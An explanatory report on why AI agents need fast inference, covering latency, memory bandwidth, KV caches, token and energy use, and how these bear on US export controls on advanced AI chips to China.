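# Low-latency agentic AI, its computing needs, and US-China competition over advanced AI chips

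## What are AI agents, latency and AI accelerators?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, calling tools and reading their results before choosing the next step. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that work "with little to no human oversight" and may delegate tasks to other agents. Most agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Developers add code that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results.

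Language models use computing power for training and inference. Training builds the model. In the first stage of training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which happens whenever someone uses it. An agent performs inference repeatedly as it works.

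### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to find out why a monthly sales report leaves out the last day of each month, and to fix the fault. A chatbot would reply once, with perhaps 500 tokens of advice. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one. The programmer would still have to edit the files and test the result.

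A coding agent does those jobs too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, the coding agent of the US company OpenAI. The agent's software first combines the programmer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model reads the prompt and writes new tokens, which form either a final message to the programmer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final message.

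Fixing the sales report might take six rounds, in the same order as a test task in *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026). The model requests the file that builds the report, then searches the rest of the code for the function that works out the dates. It writes a corrected file, runs the program's tests, and requests any remaining error messages. In the sixth round, it summarizes its changes for the programmer.

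Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent with two mid-sized models on five sets of test tasks. When reasoning was switched on, it made up 29% to 68% of the tokens the models wrote. Programmers have to wait while the model produces this text, even if they never read it.

The rounds depend on one another, since the model cannot correct a line before finding it or test a correction before making it. An agent can do some work in parallel, by requesting several files at once or handing part of the job to a second agent, but in practice agents do this only a little. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected records of about 4,300 working sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Claude Code, the coding agent of the US company Anthropic. The average step contained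 1.2 tool calls.

In the same records, a request led on average to 8.8 runs of the model and 10.8 tool calls, and took 4.3 minutes. A few very long requests pull these averages up. The median request took 38 seconds and two tool calls, while one in a hundred took 44 minutes or more. The developers were mostly building research software, so other users may show a different pattern. Benchmark tasks tend to run longer than these real requests. In most of the set-ups that Yuan and colleagues tested, the agent averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task.

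### Latency for one token, one step and one task

Latency is the delay that a user or agent experiences. For a single token, engineers call the time between one token and the next the time per output token. At 50 tokens per second, it is 20 milliseconds. That speed is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 tokens per second for Claude Code and 34 for Codex, including the pause before the first token of each step.

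A step takes longer than its tokens alone, because the model must first read the new input and the tool must then run. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, express the duration of a whole task as a sum over its steps. Leaving out queues and other overheads, it is:

task time = sum over all steps of (wait for the first token + tokens written × time per token + tool time)

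The figures below for the earlier sales report example are invented but plausible. Each of the six steps begins with a 2-second wait, after which the model writes 500 tokens. The tools take 30 seconds in total, an average of 5 seconds per step, though most of that time is spent on the tests. The table compares an ordinary speed with one 2.5 times as fast.

| Delay | At 50 tokens per second | At 125 tokens per second |
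|---|---|---|
| One token | 20 milliseconds | 8 milliseconds |
| One step (average) | 17 seconds | 11 seconds |
| The whole task | 102 seconds | 66 seconds |

The delay per token falls by 60%, but the task time falls by only 35%. Even if the tokens took no time, the task would still last 42 seconds. Ali and colleagues make the general point that faster tokens help little once the model spends less time writing than the tools spend running.

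The evidence is mixed on how near real agents are to that point. Zhu and colleagues found that in the median request in their records, the model took 29 seconds and the tools took 0.3 seconds. Running the model on faster chips would therefore shorten the typical request considerably. It would do much less for the slowest requests, because a small number of very slow tool calls took up most of the tool time. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time, and tools accounted for about 60% of the response time across all requests.

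Yuan and colleagues found that writing output, as opposed to reading input, took between 91.0% and 98.6% of the model's time, provided that the system kept its results from earlier steps and did not have to reread the whole history.

Extra speed matters little for a chatbot once it writes faster than its user can read. People read perhaps four or five words a second, so a chatbot that writes 50 tokens per second is already well ahead of them. But people don't read along with an agent's intermediate steps, and each token in those steps delays everything after it, so faster generation still helps.

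### Throughput, accelerators and memory bandwidth

Throughput is the total number of tokens that a chip or cluster produces per second for all its users. A chip that serves 100 people at 50 tokens per second each has a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second. If its operator instead served ten people at 150 tokens per second each, they would get answers three times as fast, but throughput would fall to 1,500. These figures are again invented, but Ali and colleagues regard the trade-off between speed and throughput as intrinsic to the way chips serve many users at once.

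AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models. They perform far more operations at once than ordinary processors do. The best known are the US company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used for computer games. Google's tensor processing units and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend chips are also accelerators.

An accelerator needs fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. A model consists of billions of learned numbers, and the chip has to read these from its memory again for each new token. The rate at which it can read them is called memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100, which many data centres still use, reads 3.35 terabytes per second, and the newer B200 reads about 8. When a chip generates a single stream of text, memory bandwidth limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Most accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks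 of memory chips beside the processor.

### Which tasks need speed, and which can wait

AI companies' prices show how much their customers value speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers offers Claude Opus 5.5 at up to 2.5 times its normal output speed for $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $20. The answers are no better. Anthropic's *Batch processing* guide offers the same model for $10 to customers who can wait up to 24 hours, although most jobs finish within one hour. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* page guarantees more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, at a 99% service level.

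Work that can wait includes testing a model on thousands of questions, checking users' posts against a website's rules, summarising large datasets and writing product descriptions in bulk. Some agent work can wait too, since Anthropic's batch service can run agents that use certain tools, such as web search.

Speed matters most when a person is waiting for each result, like the programmer with the faulty sales report. When Anthropic first introduced fast mode, for an earlier model, it recommended it for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous runs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude fast mode trades your wallet for speed*. This weakens the argument that agents in general need fast chips, since long autonomous runs are what distinguish them from chatbots. Price was probably part of the reason for the recommendation, because fast mode then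 cost up to six times the standard rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, it costs twice the standard rate.

Speed can matter for very long tasks even if nobody is watching. A thousand steps like those in the table would take 4.7 hours at the ordinary speed and 3.1 at the higher one, so an agent that started in the evening would finish before morning either way. Ten thousand steps would take 47 hours or 31, a difference of 16 hours. Speed also matters when somebody else sets the deadline. An agent that defends a computer network has to act before an intruder copies the files, so it can't wait for discounted overnight processing.

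### Why the chips matter to the United States and China

Only a few companies, in a few countries, can make leading accelerators. US firms, above all Nvidia, design them, while Taiwanese and South Korean firms make most of their critical parts, including the processors and the high-bandwidth memory. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that demand for both has outrun supply. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for the sale of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that the chips would help China modernise its armed forces and monitor its citizens. It has since loosened parts of the policy. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip less advanced than its best, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. On 3 December 2026 a Senate committee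 questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of US chips into China. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a wider debate over whether Washington does enough to keep such chips out of the country.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The argument that fast agents make these chips a strategic resource, and that the United States should withhold them from China, combines four claims.

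1. Agents need much fast computing. This would be wrong, or much weaker, if most of their valuable work could wait overnight, or if slow tools took up most of their time.
2. Fast computing needs scarce chips. Better software, or a larger number of ordinary chips, might provide the same speed.
3. Scarce chips confer power. A country could have far more of them than its rival and gain little from it, for instance if armies and businesses were slow to make use of agents.
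4. Export controls keep the chips from China. Buyers may smuggle them, and Chinese manufacturers may produce good enough substitutes. A company may also rent what it cannot buy. Chinese firms could lawfully use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reported, until the US government restricted the practice in 2026.

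Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Customers are willing to pay double for speed, which suggests that some agents need fast computing, but this has no bearing on whether an army with faster agents would win a war. Even if the controls kept every advanced chip out of China, they would achieve little if the chips gave no great advantage.

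## Why is an agent's speed limited by memory bandwidth?

For each new token, an accelerator rereads a large model's learned numbers from memory. These come to tens of gigabytes, and the chip can do the arithmetic far faster than the numbers arrive. This reading time adds up over an agent's many steps.

### Prefill and decode

During inference, a model reads its input in a phase called prefill and writes its output in a phase called decode. Both phases run the same calculation. A language model is a stack of layers containing learned numbers called parameters, or weights. Llama 3.1 70B, from the US company Meta, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. Each layer multiplies a token's representation by large tables of weights, then uses a mechanism called attention to draw in information from earlier tokens. For attention, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and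 a value, and stores them in the KV cache.

Prefill processes the whole input together. With a 2,000-token prompt, the chip loads the first layer's weights, applies them to all 2,000 tokens, and moves on to the second layer. It reads each weight once and uses it 2,000 times, so the speed of its arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. At the end, the KV cache holds the prompt's keys and values, and the model has produced a probability for each possible next token.

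Decode then repeats a short cycle:

1. The software picks a token from the probabilities.
2. The chip passes this one token through all the layers, reading each layer's weights on the way.
3. In every layer, attention compares the token with the stored keys and combines the stored values, so the chip reads the KV cache as well.
4. The chip adds the new token's keys and values to the cache, and the last layer yields the probabilities for the following token.

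The chip can't start generating a token until it has finished the previous one, because each token is part of the input for the next. It also has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token. The weights take up tens of gigabytes, but the fast memory on a GPU's processor holds only tens of megabytes, so newer data has overwritten the first layer's weights by the time the chip reaches the last layer. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), each weight is used for only one token each time it is read, and the arithmetic units sit idle between reads.

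### The lower bound on time per token

Ali and colleagues put a floor under the time per output token. It is the larger of two quantities:

reading time = (W + KV) / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × N × B / peak arithmetic speed

W is the size of the weights in bytes, KV the size of the KV cache, N the number of parameters, and B the batch size, which is 1 for a single stream. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The formula uses the larger quantity rather than the sum because a chip can calculate while it reads.

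At one byte per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model has 70 gigabytes of weights. An H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. A single stream on one H100 therefore cannot exceed 48 tokens per second, however good the software is.

The arithmetic takes 140 billion operations per token, and the H100's relevant peak speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 trillion, but a footnote in its data sheet explains that the listed speeds assume sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips weights that developers have set to zero, and that ordinary speeds are half as high. Ali and colleagues give a peak of about 1,000 trillion, which matches the ordinary speed for 16-bit operations, so they may have taken it from the wrong row of Nvidia's specifications.

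At 1,979 trillion operations per second, the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, and reading the weights takes about 300 times as long. With the paper's lower figure for operations per second, the ratio would be 150, and memory bandwidth would still limit a single stream. The difference matters more when an operator serves many streams at once. Ignoring the KV cache, arithmetic becomes the limit at roughly 300 streams with the higher figure and 150 with the lower one.

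Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory would not make it generate a single stream of text any faster. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study of theoretical limits by Nvidia researchers, found that small batches use 1% or less of a chip's main arithmetic units.

Prefill is much faster per token than writing. On an H100, the same model takes at least 0.14 seconds to read a 2,000-token prompt and at least 42 seconds to write 2,000 tokens.

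### Long contexts add to the reading

The KV cache grows with every token the agent reads or writes. Ali and colleagues calculate its size as:

KV bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. KV heads are separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is the number of entries in each key or value. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, eight KV heads and a head size of 128. At one byte per number, each token of context takes up 163,840 bytes, or about 160 kilobytes.

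A context of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up about 20 gigabytes. The context and the weights together need 90 gigabytes, more than the H100's 80. The H200, a later Nvidia chip with 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, can hold both.

| Chip and context | Data read per token | Minimum time per token | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, short context | 70 GB | 21 ms | 48 tokens per second |
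| H200, short context | 70 GB | 15 ms | 69 tokens per second |
| H200, 128,000 tokens | 90 GB | 19 ms | 53 tokens per second |

The long context cuts the H200's speed by almost a quarter. Contexts of this length are common for coding agents. In Zhu and colleagues' records, the median step drew on about 119,000 tokens of stored history and wrote only 214 new ones. Zhao and Liu (2026) report in *Heterogeneous Computing* that coding agents' contexts can quickly reach 300,000 tokens, and in some cases more than a million. At 160 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would need 160 gigabytes, more than an H200's entire memory.

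In smaller models, the cache accounts for a large share of memory reads at shorter context lengths than in larger ones. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) profiles an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The cache's share of all reads rose from 0.5% at 512 tokens to 24% at about 32,000.

Zhu and colleagues saw a similar slowdown in actual use of Codex, whose decode speed fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 at 185,000. They caution that context length explains only part of the variation, and that server load and model version probably contribute.

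Some model designs store much less per token. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured up to 11 gigabytes of KV cache for a single Claude Code session with the large Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Llama 3.1 70B needs about twice as much for 128,000 tokens.

### Real chips fall short of the bound

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each generating a single stream of tokens, on four Nvidia chips. The cheapest chip, the L4, has a bandwidth of only 0.3 terabytes per second. With one of the models and a short context, it took 62 milliseconds per token and used 81% of its bandwidth. The H100 took 15 milliseconds, compared with the minimum of about 4 that its bandwidth allows, and used 27%. It has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but was only about four times as fast.

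Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead. A GPU works through each layer as a series of small programs, and an ordinary processor has to start each one. On a slow chip, reading from memory takes so long that the starting time has little effect on the total. To test this, Chen used a feature that records the whole series once and replays it. The H100 became 26% faster and the L4 only 3%, as expected if launch overhead contributes to the gap. But the H100 still needed almost 12 milliseconds, about three times the bound, so the replay removed little more than a quarter of the gap, and something else must account for the rest.

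Large models probably come closer to the bound, because each small program reads far more data but takes the same time to start. Commercial serving software also already uses the replay feature. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model will run below its ceiling of 48 tokens per second on one H100. Zhu and colleagues measured a median of 47 tokens per second for Claude Code, but the similarity is a coincidence, since Anthropic's models differ in size from Llama and run on other arrangements of chips.

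### Software that speeds up a single stream

Storing the weights less precisely (quantisation) is the most direct way to raise the speed limit. Using 4 bits per parameter instead of 8 shrinks the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes and doubles the H100's limit to 96 tokens per second, though the model may lose some accuracy.

The gain from storing weights in fewer bits depends heavily on the software. When Chen cut a model from 16 bits to 4 on the L4, which should have made it almost four times as fast, three software packages gave speed-ups of 1.05, 1.4 and 3.6 times. With the best package, the L4 took 17 milliseconds per token, not far behind the H100's 12. The comparison favours the L4, since the H100 was still running 16-bit weights, but it shows how far good software can make up for a modest chip when the model is small. Cutting bits further may bring little more gain, since Zhao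 and Liu think even unconventional formats might reach only 2 bits.

Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the amount of data read from memory for each token. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. At one byte per parameter, reading those 37 gigabytes at the H100's bandwidth would take 11 milliseconds. The next token may use different experts, however, so all 671 gigabytes have to stay in memory, which is more than the combined capacity of eight H100s.

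Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time its weights are read from memory. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, as if they were a short prompt. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. Done properly, this doesn't change the quality of the output.

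Suppose a draft model with one billion parameters guesses four tokens at a time, and the large model accepts each guess with a probability of 80%, a rate chosen only for illustration. Each pass of the large model then yields 3.4 tokens on average (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴). Drafting the four tokens adds 1.2 milliseconds to the large model's 21, so the average time per token falls to 6.6 milliseconds, and the limit rises to about 150 tokens per second. If the large model rejected most of the guesses, the speedup would be small.

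Operators can also split a model across several chips, so that each stores and reads only a slice of every layer. Eight H100s together would read the 70 gigabytes in 2.6 milliseconds, which allows about 380 tokens per second. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in each layer, and adding chips does not reduce the time this takes.

Davies and colleagues modelled this for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a short context, on chips that read 4 terabytes per second. They obtained 486 tokens per second on eight chips, about 1,200 on 32 and about 2,100 on 128, so sixteen times as many chips gave little more than four times the speed. They assumed three exchanges between chips per layer, or 240 per token. With 128 chips, each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, for a total of 0.36 milliseconds per token, while reading the weights takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The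 calculation leaves out software overheads, so real systems would be slower.

Long contexts are harder to split among chips. *Helix Parallelism* (2025) gives a formula for the time each chip spends reading the cache. If the system divides the cache by KV heads, each chip must hold at least one whole head, so with eight heads per layer, using more than eight chips doesn't reduce the reading time. The paper avoids this limit by also dividing the context's text among the chips.

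Providers combine several of these methods. According to Ali and colleagues, commercial services that run models of about 70 billion parameters on GPUs deliver roughly 30 to 200 tokens per second to each user. Speeds vary partly because providers choose to serve different numbers of users at once. Designers can also increase memory bandwidth, for example by keeping the weights in memory on the processor.

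### Prefix caching keeps prefill short

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step. Unlike these methods, prefix caching avoids processing that history again. The system keeps the KV cache from the previous step, so the model processes only the new tokens. In the records of Zhu and colleagues, the median step added 875 new tokens to 119,000 old ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, the arithmetic for the new tokens takes at least 0.06 seconds. Processing the whole history again would take more than 8 seconds, twice as long as writing the step's 214 tokens.

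Zhu and colleagues found that the cache supplied 95.7% of all input tokens. The share was 97.5% when a step followed a tool result, but 84% when it followed a message from the user, because providers often delete a cache while the user is reading or thinking. Chang and colleagues measured cache reuse rates of up to 99% for Claude Code, but 1% or lower for a research agent that rearranges its prompt at every turn.

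A cache helps only while it fits in memory. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents sharing two H100s from 15 to 20, the agents' contexts no longer fit. The share of input that came from the cache fell from 99% to 17%, and each agent's writing speed fell from 30 to 17 tokens per second. The five extra agents account for some of that slowdown, but most of it probably came from recomputing input that was no longer in the cache.

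### From one token to a whole task

The full task-time formula of Ali and colleagues adds queueing time and overhead, such as checking the format of a tool call, to the prefill, writing and tool time of each step. After each step, the context grows by the tokens the model wrote and the result the tool returned. Later steps therefore take longer per token, and their prefill also takes longer unless a cache holds the history.

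In a simple example that ignores prefill, context growth, queues and overhead, an agent takes 50 steps. In each step, it writes 600 tokens and waits 2 seconds for a tool, so in total it writes 30,000 tokens and spends 100 seconds waiting for tools.

| Tokens per second | Writing | Tools | Whole task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 625 s | 100 s | 725 s | 1 |
| 200 | 150 s | 100 s | 250 s | 2.9 |
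| 1,000 | 30 s | 100 s | 130 s | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 3 s | 100 s | 103 s | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 s | 100 s | 100 s | 7.25 |

A chip that generates tokens 21 times as fast finishes the task only 5.6 times as fast, and no chip can finish it more than 7.25 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. Above 300 tokens per second, the agent in the example spends more time on tools than on generating tokens. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second saves another 27 seconds but would probably be very expensive.

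The speedup depends mostly on the assumed tool time. The median tool call in the records of Zhu and colleagues took 0.3 seconds. If tools took that long at each step, going from 48 to 1,000 tokens per second would make the task 14 times as fast. But a few very slow calls raise the average tool time per step to 16.8 seconds, which would make the task only 1.7 times as fast.

An agent also waits for the first token at each step, and Zhu and colleagues estimate this wait at 3.1 seconds for Codex. If a faster chip didn't shorten the wait, the example would take 880 seconds at the lower speed and 285 at the higher one, a speedup of 3.1 times instead of 5.6.

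OpenAI already offers a coding model that exceeds 1,000 tokens per second on chips from the US company Cerebras, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). Codex-Spark is fast partly because it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports that it solved 58% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 77% for the larger model. A faster agent may save little time if it has to repeat failed work.

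OpenAI also had to shorten the other terms in the formula. By its own account, it cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80% and halved the time to the first token. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) lists the work of OpenAI's interface services as one of the three main stages where Codex spends its time. OpenAI's *WebSocket Mode* guide for developers describes how to reduce this time by keeping a connection open between steps and sending only the new input. OpenAI has found that this speeds up runs with 20 or more tool calls by up to about 40%, without changing the chip.

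### Where measured agents spend their time

Several research groups have recorded how an agent's time divides between the model and everything else, and their results differ widely.

In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, tools took up the largest share of the time on general research questions, which required many web searches. *AgentCgroup* (2026) followed 144 coding tasks, each in its own container, a sealed software environment that the system has to set up first. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) compared five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a better GPU. In five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues covered, tools and other software took at least as much time as the model.

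| Study | Work | Time in the model | Time elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Benchmark tasks in Claude Code | 71–98% | 2–29% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' daily coding | about 41% | about 60% |
| *AgentCgroup* | Coding tasks in containers | 40–45% | 55–60%, including 31–48% for set-up |
| *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* | Answering questions from a document store | under 20% | 81–89% for the document search |
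| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop computer | under 30% | over 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | Machine-learning research | about 10% | 90% for running experiments |

Some of the variation comes from the work itself. Training a small model as an experiment takes hours whatever chip the agent runs on, while opening a file takes milliseconds. But Chang and colleagues stress that the shares also depend on the equipment, so the same agent can look limited by its model or by its tools, depending on which is slow. In the two-machine comparison, the better GPU reduced the model's share of the time from about 88% to 77% for an agent that makes simple tool calls. Another agent searched documents, which the ordinary processor handles. Its searches took up to 89% of the time on the machine with the better GPU, compared with 81% to 83% on the other.

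Yuan and colleagues' agents wrote only about 30 tokens per second, so the model's high share of the total time should be lower on faster hardware. *AgentLens* (2026), which traced agents built with several software frameworks, also found that agents spent most of their time waiting for the model, and that tool time varied substantially between frameworks.

The figures for tools probably overstate how much of an agent's time faster chips can't reduce. When an agent hands part of its job to a second agent, Yuan and colleagues count the second agent's entire run as one tool call. On the general research questions, these calls averaged 5 to 15 minutes, and much of that time may have been spent generating tokens. Zhu and colleagues' tool times also include calls to other agents, along with questions to the user, which no chip can speed up.

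Better software can shorten tool time too. Chang and colleagues stored results that other requests had already fetched, which cut total search time by 19%.

### How failed steps lengthen a task

The formulas so far assume that every step succeeds. Ali and colleagues also consider a task of K steps, each of which fails with probability p. If a failure forces the agent to restart the task, they multiply the expected work by 1/(1 − p)^K. If the system saves its state after each step, the agent repeats only the failed step, and the factor is 1/(1 − p).

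Under the paper's own formula, a 2% failure rate per step makes a 20-step agent take 1.5 times as long. A chip with twice the decode speed would still finish in about three-quarters of the time needed by a perfectly reliable chip at half its speed. The faster chip's advantage disappears only at about 35 steps, so the formula does not support the abstract's claim that this failure rate "erases" a twofold speed advantage at 20 steps.

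The restart formula is also too pessimistic because it counts every failed attempt as a full-length run. In a 20-step task, an agent that fails at the fifth step has run only five steps. Counting only the steps that actually run, the expected total is ((1 − p)^−K − 1)/p, or about 25 steps for a 20-step task, a factor of 1.25. By this count, retries don't cancel a twofold speed advantage until the task reaches about 62 steps.

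Tool time, however, reduces the faster chip's advantage, because generating text twice as fast does not halve the time for the whole task. By the paper's formula, the slower and more reliable chip wins at 20 steps if tools take up more than a third of its task time. With the corrected count, the share would have to be about 60%.

In practice, agents seldom restart a task when a tool call fails. They read the error message and try something else. In Yuan and colleagues' data-analysis tests, 17% to 28% of shell commands failed in three of the four set-ups. If one step in five forced a restart, a 20-step task would take 87 times as much work under the paper's formula, but no such increase occurred.

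Failures still slow an agent down, since each one adds a turn and leaves an error message in the context. Failed runs accumulated, on average, up to 1.8 times as much context as successful ones. In the worst case, a model running without its reasoning mode failed in 95% of its attempts to edit a file, and one of its runs lasted 786 turns.

Hardware and network faults, by contrast, can wipe out an agent's entire state. Chang and colleagues point out that these faults become more likely as runs stretch to several hours, and recommend saving the state at quiet moments between steps. If the system saved it after every step, a 2% failure rate would add about 2% to the work, plus the time to save and restore the state.

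## Why do fast agents need so many chips?

A provider of fast agents needs many chips because an agent processes far more tokens than a chatbot to finish a task, and a chip that generates tokens quickly for each agent produces fewer tokens in total. These effects multiply, so if a task takes ten times as many tokens and each chip produces a third as many, the provider needs thirty times as many chips for the same number of tasks.

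### How many tokens an agent uses

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models jobs such as building a board game, debugging a software project and researching a company. It reports an average of one million tokens and 90 tool calls per scenario, a sequence of up to five tasks, so a single task takes about a quarter as many. But its results for individual models are all higher than one million tokens, ranging from 1.2 million per scenario (xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast) to 4.1 million (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5). The mean across all nine was 2.2 million, or about 500,000 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used more than three times as many tokens as Grok 4.1 Fast but scored only slightly higher, at 46.4% compared with 44.3%.

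Agents use this many tokens because they send their whole history back to the model at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and an agent takes 50 steps, the model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on up to 50,000 at the last, for a total of about 1.3 million. Doubling the number of steps to 100 would roughly quadruple that total.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults, four times each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single question about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. They call the growth in input exponential, but if each step adds a similar amount, the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

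With prefix caching, the model doesn't have to reprocess most of this input. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, traced ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, which came to 752 requests and 993 million tokens. Cached history accounted for 94.8% of the tokens and the model's output for 0.4%. The average request used 1.3 million tokens, of which the model wrote only about 4,800. One engineer is a small sample, but the cached share is close to what Zhu and colleagues found among 43 developers.

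A cached token needs less computing than other tokens, but it still needs some because the chip reads the cache again for every token it writes. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that a typical step with 153,000 cached tokens uses 11.5 watt-hours. The estimate would be 0.7 if cached tokens used no energy, and 30 if the model had to process them all again. For the whole ten weeks, their method gives about 250 kilowatt-hours, while a widely used estimator that ignores input gives about 10. They caution that nobody has checked either method against metered energy for contexts this long.

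### How much more energy an agent uses

*KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) states that agentic inference uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as single-turn use. It cites *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025), whose measurements support only the lower end of that range. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a chatbot reply used 0.32 watt-hours of GPU energy, and an agent's answer used 23 or 42, depending on the type of agent. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the chatbot reply used 2.55 watt-hours and the agents' answers used 158 or 348. The agents therefore used 62 to 137 times as much energy as the chatbot.

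These ratios come from one benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions require several look-ups in Wikipedia. The two agents were also unusually thorough. One criticises its failed attempts and tries again, and the other explores many possible lines of action. Kim and colleagues chose the settings that gave the most accurate answers. The chips handled one request at a time, so they drew power while an agent waited for Wikipedia. In a commercial service, they would have worked on other requests during the wait. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that estimates which leave out such standard practices overstate a query's energy use by 4 to 20 times.

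Another test in the same paper by Kim and colleagues gave a much lower ratio. It used ReAct, a simpler agent that alternates between writing and calling tools, on a server that handled many requests together. The server could sustain 6.4 chatbot requests per second, 2.6 HotpotQA questions or 1.2 tasks on a mock shopping website. By this measure, an agent needs only about 2.5 to 5 times as much chip time as a chatbot. However, the tasks were short, with contexts of a few thousand tokens.

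Long coding tasks probably lie at the other extreme. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated a total of 250 kilowatt-hours, or about 330 watt-hours per request. That is roughly 1,000 times the 0.31 watt-hours that researchers have estimated for an ordinary chatbot query. With the estimator that ignores input, the ratio would be about 40. Both ratios are rough because the models differ.

Using several agents on one task raises consumption further, often for little benefit. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries with teams of agents on five software tasks, such as writing code and finding security flaws, using six open-weight models, which anyone can download. On average, the teams used 6.4 times as much energy and took 6.1 times as long, yet a single query was the most accurate method for four of the five tasks. Teams did better only at finding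 security flaws. Most of these tasks suit a single query, so the results are weak evidence about work that takes dozens of steps.

*Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on a task that does require several steps, repairing faults in a telephone network. With one small model, teams used up to 23.9 times as much energy as a single agent, and with a newer one, up to 4 times as much. Neither model repaired faults more reliably in a team.

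An agent working alone can also waste tokens. When Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same agent on the same fault, accuracy rose slightly from the run that used the fewest tokens to the next, then levelled off. In the runs that used more tokens, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Kim and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns for the agent that criticises its own attempts. Early on, 9 more seconds of work raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, but a later gain of the same size took 270 seconds.

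### Why faster writing lowers a chip's output

A chip that serves a single agent reads all the model's weights to produce one token. Batching spreads that reading over several agents. The chip loads a layer's weights, applies them to the latest token of every agent in the batch, and moves on to the next layer. Each agent has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately. If memory bandwidth is the limit, then with B agents in the batch:

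tokens per second for each agent = memory bandwidth / (W + B × KV)

The chip's throughput is B times this speed. Adding agents slows each of them down but raises throughput, because each read of the weights serves all of them.

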